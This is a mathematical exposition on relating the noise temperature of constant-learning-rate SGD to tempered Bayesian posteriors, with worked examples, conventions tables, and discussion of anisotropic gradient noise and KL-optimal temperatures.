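# Which Bayesian posterior temperature, if any, matches stochastic gradient descent

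## Tempered posteriors, gradient noise and three ways of writing a temperature

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, lowers a loss function in many small steps, each computed from a small random batch of training examples instead of the whole dataset. When the step length, or learning rate, stays constant, the parameters generally keep jittering around a minimum of the loss, a little like a particle in a warm fluid. Researchers often describe the size of the jitter by a temperature that depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

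Bayesian statistics also has a temperature. A Bayesian analysis puts a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of picking the best one, and the temperature controls how tightly that distribution concentrates around the settings that fit the data. A higher temperature spreads both SGD and the Bayesian distribution further from the minimum. Whether the two temperatures are the same quantity depends partly on units and conventions, and partly on whether SGD settles into a distribution of the right shape.

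### The tempered posterior

A statistical model gives each observation x a probability p(x|w) that depends on the parameters w. For n training examples the loss is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i|w),

the negative log-likelihood averaged over the examples (logarithms are natural throughout). Cross-entropy and squared error, the two most common training losses, both have this form. A prior φ(w) is a probability density over the parameters, chosen before any data arrive. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the whole dataset, which is exp(−nL_n(w)), and the normalised product is the posterior.

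To temper the posterior, one raises the likelihood to a power β first:

p_β(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)).

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) uses this definition, in which β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 only the prior remains, and as β grows without limit the distribution collapses onto the best-fitting parameters, as *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes. Ordinary Bayes has β = 1, with higher values called colder and lower values hotter.

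Whole-number values of β have a plain reading. Setting β = 3 gives the posterior that would result from copying every training example three times and treating the copies as independent evidence. Hence the name "effective sample size" for the product nβ. (In the literature on sampling algorithms the same phrase means the number of independent draws that a correlated chain is worth, which is a different quantity.)

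### β, nβ and τ

Physicists write the same family of distributions with a temperature that divides the energy. If the average loss plays the part of the energy and the prior is flat, the tempered posterior becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−L_n(w)/τ), with τ = 1/(nβ).

This τ is the loss-scale temperature. It has the units of the average loss and is the natural scale for SGD, which follows gradients of the average loss rather than the summed loss. The remaining conversions are nβ = 1/τ and β = 1/(nτ).

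Watanabe derived the setting β = 1/log n for his criterion WBIC from the behaviour of the posterior in large samples. The image collection CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images. The natural logarithm of 50,000 is about 10.8, so β is about 0.092.

| Setting, with n = 50,000 | β | nβ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 1 | 50,000 | 0.00002 |
| β = 1/log n | 0.092 | about 4,600 | about 0.00022 |
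| A cold posterior | 10 | 500,000 | 0.000002 |

The three values of τ have very different effects, although all are tiny. If a parameter setting's average loss is 0.001 above the minimum, its density under ordinary Bayes with a flat prior is lower than the density at the minimum by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. At β = 1/log n, the factor is only about 100.

The dataset size n in these formulas complicates comparisons between experiments. A loss-scale temperature τ of 0.0002 is ordinary Bayes for 5,000 examples, since nτ = 1. For 50,000 examples, the same τ gives β = 0.1, which is ten times hotter than Bayes. So an SGD temperature in units of loss doesn't determine β, or whether SGD is hotter than Bayes, unless n is also given.

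### Tempering the prior as well

Much of the work on Bayesian neural networks uses another convention. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from a density proportional to exp(−U(w)/T), where

U(w) = nL_n(w) − log φ(w).

Here both the prior and the likelihood are raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. A cold posterior has T below 1, and the cold posterior effect is the finding that some networks predict better at such a T than at T = 1. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) also temper both factors in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, but they list several papers that found improvements from tempering the likelihood alone.

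With a Gaussian prior, tempering the whole posterior differs from tempering only the likelihood by a rescaling of the prior variance. Let the prior have mean zero and variance s² in each parameter, so that φ(w) is proportional to exp(−|w|²/(2s²)). Raising it to the power 1/T gives exp(−|w|²/(2Ts²)), a Gaussian with variance Ts². A posterior with both factors at temperature T and prior variance s² is therefore the same as one with only the likelihood tempered, at β = 1/T, and prior variance Ts². If T = 0.1 and s² = 1, the equivalent likelihood-only posterior has β = 10 and a prior variance of 0.1. Two papers that both report "β = 10 with a unit Gaussian prior" may have sampled from different distributions, but changing the prior variance in one would make them match. Rescaling is not enough for other priors such as the heavy-tailed Student-t, whose tails also become thinner when it is raised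 to a power above 1.

The convention of Wenzel and colleagues has an advantage for comparison with SGD. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights to the loss. If that penalty equals −(1/n) log φ(w), SGD minimises U(w)/n, and the fully tempered density is proportional to exp(−(U(w)/n)/τ) with τ = T/n. This does not require a flat prior. The density's peak also stays at the minimum of U at every temperature. Tempering only the likelihood moves the peak towards the centre of the prior as β falls, whereas changing the learning rate does not move the minimum of a fixed training objective.

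### Noise in a minibatch gradient

SGD replaces the gradient of L_n by an average over a random minibatch of B examples:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ĝ_B(w_t),

where η is the learning rate and ĝ_B the minibatch gradient. On average ĝ_B equals the full gradient. Its scatter around that average is the gradient noise. If C(w) denotes the covariance of the per-example gradients across the training set, an average of B independent draws has covariance C(w)/B, and the noise in the parameter step has covariance η²C(w)/B. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the same approximation "up to finite-population corrections". For a minibatch drawn without replacement the correction is a factor (n − B)/(n − 1), which is about 0.997 for B = 128 and n = 50,000, and zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

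Gradient noise normally remains at the minimum, where the per-example gradients sum to zero but are usually not zero individually. For least-squares regression, *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) splits the noise into one part proportional to the distance from the optimum and another that depends only on the residuals, the errors that the best fit still makes. If the model fits every example exactly, the residuals are zero and the second part disappears. SGD then stops moving once it reaches the optimum, so a positive temperature would be the wrong description.

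### Why constant-rate SGD can have a stationary distribution

If every minibatch is a fresh random draw, the next position of SGD depends only on the current position and that draw, so SGD is a Markov chain. A distribution π is stationary for this chain if, whenever w_t has distribution π, w_{t+1} has it too. The parameters then keep moving, but the probability of finding them in any given region no longer changes.

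An example with a single parameter w, loss w²/2 and learning rate 0.1 shows how this happens. Each step multiplies w by 0.9 and adds noise of variance v. If w has mean zero and variance V before the step, its variance afterwards is 0.81V + v. The variance stays the same when V = v/0.19, or about 5.3v. If V is smaller than this, the noise adds more variance than the pull towards the minimum removes, so the spread grows; if V is larger, the spread shrinks. If the learning rate instead decays towards zero, as was the older practice, the noise also dies away and SGD can converge to a point.

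Dieuleveut and colleagues prove a general version for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. If the learning rate η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature and the noise meets certain conditions, the chain converges exponentially fast to a unique stationary distribution. Its oscillations are typically of order √η. The distribution's mean is the minimiser when the loss is quadratic, but in general it differs from the minimiser by an amount proportional to η.

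Neural-network losses are not convex, and for such losses the noise determines whether SGD has a unique stationary distribution. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) proves uniqueness by assuming, in effect, that the chain can reach every region that matters from any starting point. Noise from a finite dataset may not allow this. *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) studies a setting where each step applies one of a finite list of maps. For one class of non-convex losses, the parameter space then splits into a part that the chain eventually leaves for good and separate regions that it cannot leave. If there is more than one such region, there is more than one stationary distribution, and the starting point affects which of them describes the run. A tempered posterior, by contrast, is a single distribution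 once the prior, the data and β are fixed.

Most comparisons therefore concern one neighbourhood of one minimum. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, justify this by the classical result that the time a noisy process needs to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. SGD can then stay in a deep basin long enough to reach a "quasi-stationary" distribution there. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) covers the whole loss landscape. It reports that constant-rate SGD visits the connected sets of critical points (places where the gradient vanishes) with frequencies that follow a Boltzmann–Gibbs law, decreasing exponentially with energy divided by temperature. The temperature is the step size, and the energy is a quantity that the analysis assigns to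 each set, so the result gives a τ only if this energy is proportional to the loss.

### Regular models, singular models and λ

The shape of the loss near its minimum also matters. Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move, is positive definite everywhere. At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution, this matrix equals the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss, so in a regular model the minimum is a single point and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. All other models are singular. Neural networks are singular partly because, if a network ignores the output of a hidden unit, the weights leading into that unit can take any value without changing the loss.

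The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss threshold approaches the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, with an additional power of log(1/ε) in some singular models.

Two models with one parameter show the difference. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If a model takes the mean to be w, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by w²/2. If it takes the mean to be w², the excess is w⁴/2. The second model is singular both because w and −w give the same distribution and because the curvature at zero vanishes. The factor ½ does not affect the exponent and can be ignored. The condition w² ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the first model has λ = 1/2. The condition w⁴ ≤ ε holds on an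 interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so the second has λ = 1/4. When ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the first interval shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002 and the second from 0.2 to 0.02. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a singular one has at most that. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same definition to a small ball around one trained parameter, which gives the local learning coefficient (LLC).

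λ enters the comparison of temperatures because it fixes how much excess loss a given temperature produces. Under a density proportional to exp(−w²/τ) the average of w² is τ/2. Under exp(−w⁴/τ) the average of w⁴ is τ/4. In both cases the average excess loss is λτ. An observer who sees a loss hovering 0.001 above its minimum would infer τ = 0.002 in the first case and τ = 0.004 in the second, so the height of the training loss alone does not reveal a temperature. And the inference presupposes that the density has this exponential form. Levine makes the corresponding reservation about the theory of λ as a whole: it is exact for Bayesian learning, but not directly for SGD.

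### The question in exact form

Some processes do have the tempered posterior as their stationary distribution. Levine gives the standard one, a continuous-time diffusion that drifts down the gradient of nβL_n(w) − log φ(w) with random noise of equal strength in every direction. The experimenter chooses how much noise to add to this diffusion. In SGD, the noise also depends on the data through C(w), and the experimenter controls only η and B. Lavie and colleagues therefore limit the familiar temperature proportional to η/B to special cases, such as noise of nearly equal size in all directions. Mandt and colleagues seek only an approximate match, tuning SGD until its stationary distribution is as close as possible to the posterior.

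SGD's stationary distribution can differ from every tempered posterior, even in linear regression. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) shows, for a continuous-time model of SGD, that the step size can limit how many moments of the stationary distribution exist. When it does, the distribution's tails are heavier than Gaussian. With a flat or Gaussian prior and Gaussian errors of known variance, the tempered posterior of a linear regression is Gaussian at every β, so all its moments exist. No choice of β can therefore reproduce the heavy tails, though the two distributions may still agree closely where SGD spends most of its time.

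So fix a loss, a prior, a learning rate η and a batch size B, and let π be the stationary or quasi-stationary distribution of SGD around a given minimum. Is there a single number β > 0 such that, throughout that neighbourhood,

π(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)),

and if there is none, how close does the best β come?

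## The temperature of SGD when gradient noise is the same in every direction

A single β exists in one idealised case. If the gradient noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point, and the learning rate is small, SGD's stationary distribution is a tempered posterior. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) studied this case for neural networks in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, as did later papers.

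### From the update rule to a density

The derivation begins by splitting the minibatch gradient into the full gradient and an error:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L_n(w_t) + ηe_t.

The error e_t has mean zero and covariance C/B. It is an average of B separate contributions, so by the central limit theorem it is roughly Gaussian when B is large enough.

Now let each step take an amount of time η. During that time the gradient moves the parameters by −η∇L_n, and the noise adds a random displacement with covariance η²C/B, which is η times ηC/B. So noise accumulates at the rate ηC/B per unit of time, and SGD approximates the stochastic differential equation

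dw = −∇L_n(w) dt + (ηC/B)^{1/2} dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. As Jastrzębski and colleagues stress, η and B enter this equation only through their ratio. Two runs with the same η/B are a finer and a coarser approximation of the same diffusion.

If C = σ²I, with I the identity matrix, the equation becomes

dw = −∇L_n(w) dt + √(2τ) dW, with 2τ = ησ²/B.

In a stationary density π, two flows of probability can cancel. The gradient carries probability downhill, with flow −π∇L_n, while diffusion carries it from crowded regions to sparse ones, with flow −τ∇π. Their sum is zero everywhere if ∇log π = −∇L_n/τ, which gives

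π(w) ∝ exp(−L_n(w)/τ), with τ = ησ²/(2B).

Substituting τ = 1/(nβ) turns this into the Bayesian quantities:

β = 2B/(nησ²) and nβ = 2B/(ησ²).

Without a weight penalty, SGD matches a tempered posterior with a flat prior. If the penalty corresponds to the prior, SGD matches a posterior that tempers both the likelihood and the prior.

Because n appears in β but not in τ, keeping β constant on a larger dataset would require B/η to grow in proportion to n. This connects the formula to Smith and Le's batch-size law.

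### What the derivation assumes

Small steps matter because the diffusion ignores the length of each step. For a loss hw²/2 with one parameter and curvature h, the exact stationary variance of SGD is

V = τ/(h(1 − ηh/2)),

whereas the diffusion gives τ/h. At η = 0.1 and h = 1 the exact variance is about 5% larger. It is twice as large at ηh = 1, and it grows without limit as ηh approaches 2. A finite learning rate therefore makes steep directions hotter than shallow ones even if the noise is perfectly isotropic (equal in every direction).

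Jastrzębski and colleagues looked for where the approximation fails by starting from η = 0.1 and B = 50 and multiplying both by the same factor. The learning curves agreed up to a certain factor and then separated, more so with a smaller training set. Plausible causes are that the steps become too long and that the central limit argument weakens when a batch is a large part of the dataset.

The noise must also be constant. Suppose it is isotropic but grows with the loss, so that σ² = a + bΔ, where Δ is the excess of L_n over its minimum. Balancing the flows now gives

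π(w) ∝ (a + bΔ)^{−(1 + 2B/(ηb))},

a power of the loss instead of an exponential. No value of τ reproduces this density, which has much heavier tails. The assumption is not far-fetched, because in least-squares regression part of the gradient noise does grow with distance from the optimum.

Finally, SGD must run long enough to equilibrate. In a direction with curvature h, the effect of the starting point decays over roughly 1/(ηh) steps. For η = 0.1 and h = 0.001, that is 10,000 steps, or about 26 passes through 50,000 examples at B = 128. In a perfectly flat direction, SGD never equilibrates unless something else, such as a weight penalty, confines the parameters.

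Moving between minima can take far longer. Jastrzębski and colleagues allow exponentially long times, and then compare the probabilities of ending near two minima. In the notation used here, the odds of minimum 1 against minimum 2 are

√(det H₂/det H₁) · exp((L₂ − L₁)/τ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at each minimum and L the loss there. Raising τ weakens the influence of the loss difference, so width counts for more. The paper itself calls these assumptions too restrictive to carry over directly to practical training.

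### Why η/B is not a temperature

The temperature τ divides a loss, so it must have the same units as the loss, [L]. If the parameters have units [w], a gradient has units [L]/[w] and the gradient variance σ² has units [L]²/[w]². Multiplying a gradient by η gives a change in the parameters, so η has units [w]²/[L]. Only the product ησ² has units [L]. The batch size B is a pure number, so η/B has the same units as η and cannot be a temperature on its own.

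η and B alone can't determine a posterior temperature, because η/B depends on how the parameters are scaled. Suppose we let v = w/10 and train v instead of w. Every gradient is ten times larger, so σ² is 100 times larger, and SGD needs a learning rate 100 times smaller to produce the same sequence of networks. The two runs make identical predictions at every step and have the same τ, but their values of η/B differ by a factor of 100.

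Converting τ to β also depends on the scale of the loss. In a regression with Gaussian errors of variance s², the negative log-likelihood contains the squared error divided by 2s². If SGD minimises the plain squared error, τ is in units of squared error, and the conversion requires s².

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel any overall rescaling of the weights before them. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, analysed networks in which this holds for all the weights. The loss then depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length r. Gradients shrink as r grows, and with isotropic noise the temperature that governs the direction is ησ₁²/(2r²). Here σ₁² is the variance of the minibatch gradient at r = 1, so it already includes the division by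 B.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, settles r at a definite value. For a decay coefficient α and d parameters the temperature becomes

T = √(ηασ₁²/(2(d − 1))).

So if σ₁² stays constant, quadrupling the learning rate only doubles the temperature, and changing the weight decay changes it too.

η/B is still useful for comparing runs of one network on one dataset, where σ² may change little. When Jastrzębski and colleagues trained VGG11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, they got similar learning curves from η = 0.001 with B = 128 and from η = 0.005 with B = 640. In further runs that moved from a small batch to a larger one, scaling η in proportion to B reproduced the original curve better than scaling it by the square root of the change in B. These results support the diffusion equation, but they don't test the density exp(−L_n/τ), because the equation predicts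 the same agreement for any C(w).

### The gradient variance at which SGD matches Bayes

Take n = 50,000, B = 128 and η = 0.1. The formulas reduce to τ ≈ 0.00039σ² and β = 0.0512/σ².

| Gradient variance σ² | τ | β | nβ | Matching posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00512 | 0.000002 | 10 | 500,000 | A cold posterior |
| 0.0512 | 0.00002 | 1 | 50,000 | Ordinary Bayes |
| about 0.55 | about 0.00022 | 0.092 | about 4,600 | β = 1/log n |
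| 1 | 0.00039 | 0.051 | 2,560 | Hotter than β = 1/log n |

SGD has a lower temperature than the Bayesian posterior when σ² is below 0.0512, and a higher one when σ² is above it. This threshold depends on the learning rate. With the same batch size and dataset but η = 0.001, it is 5.12.

Because σ² is an average over parameters, the number of parameters d has a large effect. The mean squared length of a per-example gradient is at least dσ². In a network with a million parameters, σ² = 0.0512 corresponds to a root-mean-square gradient length of about 226. If the length were 10, σ² would be 0.0001 and β would be 512.

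**Momentum.** Standard momentum keeps a velocity v, which it updates to μv − ηĝ_B before adding it to the parameters. Each gradient therefore moves the parameters by η at once, by μη in the next step, by μ²η after that, and so on, for a total of η/(1 − μ). To leading order in η, momentum acts like a learning rate that is larger by this factor:

τ ≈ ησ²/(2B(1 − μ)).

The exact variance for the one-parameter quadratic loss agrees with this when ηh is small. With the common choice μ = 0.9, SGD's temperature is ten times higher, and the thresholds fall to 0.00512 for Bayes and about 0.055 for β = 1/log n. Some implementations multiply each new gradient by 1 − μ, which cancels the correction.

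**Sampling without replacement.** With the noise covariance that Jastrzębski and colleagues give for minibatches without repeated examples, the temperature becomes

τ = (ησ²/2)(1/B − 1/n).

The correction is negligible in the worked example, but a batch of half the dataset halves τ.

That correction assumes a fresh draw for every batch. Training programs usually shuffle the dataset and work through all of it before shuffling again. If the parameters barely move during one pass, the errors of its minibatches add up to zero, since together the batches contain every example once. In directions that take much longer than one pass to equilibrate, most of the noise cancels, and the formula overstates the temperature. In the worked example one pass is about 390 steps, so this affects directions with curvature well below 0.026.

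### Gradient noise in actual networks

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the formula in a setting built to satisfy its assumptions. They ran gradient descent on a function of three parameters and added isotropic noise. The average loss and the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is, both matched the values implied by the predicted exponential density.

They also measured the gradient variance in a narrow version of the image classifier ResNet-18, with 43,692 parameters, on CIFAR-10. Each run lasted a million steps at B = 128. The variance changed from run to run, mainly with the product of learning rate and weight decay. At a weight decay of 0.1, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to about 0.32 lowered the temperature computed from the measured variance, although it should have risen under the simple rule.

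Ordinary Bayes has T = 1/n, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 images. If ηα = 0.0001, the isotropic formula gives this temperature at σ₁² ≈ 0.35. As far as the formula applies, a measured σ₁² above this value means that SGD is hotter than Bayes, and one below it means that SGD is colder.

The weight lengths in these runs matched the theory well, except at large learning rates and weight decays. This is weaker evidence for a Bayesian temperature than it might seem, because the predicted length depends on the total noise, not on how it is spread across directions. Sadrtdinov and colleagues say that gradient noise in real networks is not the same in every direction, and for those networks they replace the loss in the exponent with an unknown function.

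The training loss gives another, rougher check on τ. Under the isotropic formula, the average excess loss λτ equals dτ/2 if the loss curves upward quadratically in all d directions. Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so this excess cannot be larger than the training loss. In one comparison of training schedules, Jastrzębski and colleagues report a loss of 0.056 for VGG11 trained at a constant learning rate. VGG11 has roughly ten million parameters, so τ would be at most about 10⁻⁸. With 50,000 examples, β would then have to be above 1,000, which would make SGD far colder than Bayes. In the worked example, the same τ would require σ² below 0.00003.

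This estimate assumes that the loss curves in ten million directions, all equally noisy. If the loss rises in only a few thousand directions, the same 0.056 is consistent with a temperature thousands of times higher. The height of the loss can't distinguish these cases, because for a quadratic loss and small steps its average excess is η tr(C)/(4B), which depends on the total gradient variance, tr(C), but not on how that variance is divided among the directions. Jastrzębski and colleagues obtain the corresponding result under a different assumption, that C equals the matrix of second derivatives. Mandt and colleagues also work with unequal noise.

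### Published formulas with other factors

Jastrzębski and colleagues print the density as exp(−L/(2T)) with T = ησ²/B, which gives τ = 2ησ²/B. Their own stochastic differential equation gives ησ²/(2B), a quarter of that value. The variance they derive elsewhere in the paper agrees with ησ²/(2B), so the 2 in the exponent appears to belong in the numerator. Using the printed density would lower the Bayes threshold in the worked example from 0.0512 to 0.0128.

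Differences in the factor of n are larger and often come from the choice of energy. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, use the average loss, so ordinary Bayes has an inverse temperature of n, the number of examples. They call this correspondence between statistics and physics "just a pattern matching exercise". Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, use the summed loss, so ordinary Bayes has temperature 1. Both choices are sound, but they give different formulas for the temperature of SGD.

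| Convention | Density, with a flat prior | Ordinary Bayes | SGD with isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-scale temperature τ | exp(−L_n/τ) | τ = 1/n | τ = ησ²/(2B) |
| Inverse temperature of Chen and colleagues | exp(−(nβ)L_n) | nβ = n | nβ = 2B/(ησ²) |
| Temperature T of Baldock and Marzari | exp(−nL_n/T) | T = 1 | T = nησ²/(2B) |

So n is either absent from SGD's temperature or, when that temperature is measured relative to Bayes, in the numerator. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) puts it in the denominator. An appendix takes the gradient covariance to be the identity and gives SGD's temperature as T = η(n − B)/(2nB), which is close to η/(2B) for small batches. The paper's stochastic differential equation then has the stationary density exp(−L/T), but the appendix prints exp(−nL/T) and summarises the temperature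 as proportional to η/(nB).

The extra n makes SGD appear colder than Bayes when it is actually hotter. With η = 0.1, B = 128, n = 50,000 and σ² = 1, the density that follows from the equation has β ≈ 0.051, about 20 times hotter than Bayes, while the printed density has β ≈ 2,600. Setting the covariance to the identity also drops σ² from the formula, so η/B alone appears to set the temperature. The main results of Cullen and colleagues, exact formulas for the local learning coefficients of small networks with quadratic activations, do not depend on this conversion.

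## Why one temperature rarely fits every direction

The formula τ = ησ²/(2B) requires gradient noise of the same strength in every direction, which real networks don't have. If the noise differs between directions but stays constant near the minimum, and the loss there is quadratic, SGD's stationary distribution is approximately Gaussian, and its covariance solves a simple matrix equation. In most cases, the distribution's relative widths in different directions don't match those of any tempered posterior.

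### The covariance of SGD's cloud

Let w* be the minimum, u = w − w* the displacement from it, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*. Near w* the gradient is Hu, so one step of SGD is

u_{t+1} = (I − ηH)u_t + ηe_t,

where the gradient error e_t has covariance C/B as before. If u has covariance Σ before the step and again after it, then

Σ = (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + η²C/B.

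Multiplying out and dropping ηHΣH, which is negligible when the learning rate is small, leaves

HΣ + ΣH = ηC/B.

The left side of this Lyapunov equation is the rate at which the gradient shrinks the cloud, and the right side is the rate at which noise spreads it. Mandt and colleagues derive the equation from the continuous-time version of SGD. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) proves that it gives the leading-order covariance near a nondegenerate optimum, and the paper's SGD simulations agree. *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (2022) also obtains a Gaussian limit as the dataset grows, provided no probability escapes to infinity.

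When H and C share eigenvectors, the equation splits into a separate one for each direction. In a direction with curvature h_i and noise variance c_i, SGD has variance ηc_i/(2Bh_i). A tempered posterior with a flat prior has variance 1/(nβh_i) there. The two agree if β equals

β_i = 2B/(nηc_i).

The curvature cancels, leaving the isotropic formula with c_i in place of σ². A direction with ten times the noise variance therefore has ten times the temperature.

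The converse also holds, whether or not H and C share eigenvectors. If Σ is the covariance (nβH)⁻¹ of some tempered posterior, then HΣ + ΣH is 2/(nβ) times the identity, so by the Lyapunov equation C must also be a multiple of the identity. For a quadratic loss, constant noise and small steps, a single β therefore fits every direction only if the noise is isotropic.

### Noise shaped like the curvature

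Statistical theory suggests a different shape for C. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution of the data, then at that setting both the Hessian and the gradient covariance equal the Fisher information in large samples. Putting C = H into the Lyapunov equation gives

Σ = (η/2B) I.

SGD's iterates then spread equally in all directions, whatever the curvature, because steep directions have more noise but also a proportionally stronger pull back to the minimum. The ordinary posterior has covariance (nH)⁻¹, so it is narrow in steep directions and wide in shallow ones. Matching the two in direction i requires an inverse temperature of 2B/(nηh_i), so a single β fits every direction only if all the curvatures are equal. If they range from 0.01 to 10, the temperature in the steepest direction is 1,000 times that in the shallowest.

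Trained classifiers don't satisfy C = H exactly. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that each training image has one fixed label, so a correctly specified network would have to assign that label probability 1. With the usual softmax output, the probability approaches 1 only as the weights grow without limit, and every per-example gradient then approaches zero.

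Noise and curvature are still related. Zhang and colleagues fitted c_i ∝ h_i^γ within single fully connected layers, with γ between 1 and 2. It was close to 1 for squared error and larger for cross-entropy. SGD's variance in a direction is then proportional to h_i^(γ−1), while the posterior's is proportional to 1/h_i. With cross-entropy, SGD's variance can therefore be largest in the directions of highest curvature, where the posterior's is smallest. If one direction has 100 times the curvature of another in the same layer, its temperature is between 100 and 10,000 times higher.

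These figures rely on the direction-wise formula, which requires the Hessian and the noise covariance C to share eigenvectors. This seems approximately true. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the noise in different directions, among the 100 steepest Hessian eigendirections, was about 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of C.

### A normal model with two temperatures

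The mismatch appears even in a two-parameter model. In the web notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, Gustav Delius fits a normal distribution to n = 200 draws from a standard normal, training the mean a and the logarithm of the standard deviation s. The batch size is B = 10, and one of the learning rates is η = 2B/n = 0.1, which Delius calls Bayesian-optimal.

With z = (x − a)/s, the per-example gradient is −z/s for the mean and 1 − z² for log s. At a = 0 and s = 1, these two components have variances 1 and 2, and they are uncorrelated because z³ averages to zero. The curvatures are also 1 and 2, so the gradient covariance C and the Hessian H both equal diag(1, 2).

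| | Mean | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise variance c_i | 1 | 2 |
| Curvature h_i | 1 | 2 |
| SGD variance | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Posterior variance at β = 1 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| β_i | 1 | 0.5 |

SGD matches the ordinary Bayesian posterior for the mean. For log s it has twice the temperature, so its distribution is about 1.4 times as wide as the posterior. Correcting for the finite step size and for drawing each batch without replacement changes little here, giving β = 0.99 for the mean and 0.47 for log s.

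The notes nevertheless derive one temperature for the whole model. They use C ≈ H to obtain a round covariance, I/(2B), and then equate the round Gaussian with exp(−L_n/T), where T = η/(2B). The covariance is missing a factor of η. Even with that factor restored, the two match only when H is the identity. The notes describe the match in the regular model as excellent, but this assessment is based on plots, where a factor of 1.4 in one width is easy to miss.

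The two temperatures also depend on the choice of parameters. Training √2·log s instead of log s makes the Fisher information the identity and gives β = 1 in both directions, although the model, the data and the posterior over normal distributions are unchanged.

The matching temperature also depends on the data. For data with variance 1, the noise variance for log s is the average of z⁴, minus 1, while the curvature stays at 2. Normal data give 3 − 1 = 2. Data from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, give 6 − 1 = 5 and so β = 0.2. Uniformly distributed data give 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and β = 1.25. Even with η, B and n fixed, SGD can be five times hotter than the Bayesian posterior in this direction, or somewhat colder, depending on how the data depart from the model.

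### The closest single temperature

If no β matches exactly, one can look for the nearest. Mandt and colleagues measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from SGD's distribution q to the posterior p, which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide. For a posterior tempered at β, with both distributions Gaussian and centred on the minimum, the divergence is

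KL = ½[nβ tr(HΣ) − log det(nβHΣ) − d].

Taking the trace of the Lyapunov equation gives tr(HΣ) = η tr(C)/(2B). This settles the first term without solving for Σ. In the second term, Σ is proportional to η, so the learning rate adds only −d log η. Minimising over η yields

η = 2Bd/(nβ tr C).

Mandt and colleagues state this result for β = 1, and tempering only replaces n by nβ. Fixing η and minimising over β gives the same relation, which rearranges to

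β = 2Bd/(nη tr C) = 2B/(nησ²),

since σ² = tr(C)/d. The isotropic formula therefore survives as the best compromise, at least by this measure, even when H and C have different eigenvectors. When they share eigenvectors, the best temperature 1/β is the plain average of the direction-wise temperatures 1/β_i.

In the normal model, tr C = 3, so SGD is closest to the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the learning rate η is about 0.067 instead of 0.1. SGD's variance is then 0.0033 in both directions, which is a third too small for the mean and a third too large for log s. This change in η reduces the divergence from 0.153 to 0.059. If η stays at 0.1, the closest tempered posterior has β = 2/3.

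Another measure of closeness gives another answer. Averaging log(p/q) over the posterior reverses the KL divergence, and the best β is then the average of the β_i, which is 0.75 in the normal model. The disagreement widens with the spread of the noise. With two directions at β = 1 and β = 0.01, the best single value is about 0.02 by the measure of Mandt and colleagues and about 0.5 by the reverse. So when the noise is very unequal, "the effective temperature of SGD" has no definite value until one also names the criterion. (Mandt and colleagues do not use the reverse divergence for their general result, because it cannot be computed from H and C so simply unless the eigenvectors agree.)

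The best β can also fit badly. If half the directions have 100 times the noise variance of the others, and H and C share eigenvectors, the smallest possible divergence averages about 0.81 per direction, or 810 in total for 1,000 directions. If one eigendirection has no noise, SGD's iterates don't vary along it, and the divergence is infinite at every β. Mandt and colleagues assume that C has full rank, and suggest adding a small amount of isotropic noise to guarantee this.

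### Changing the algorithm to match the posterior

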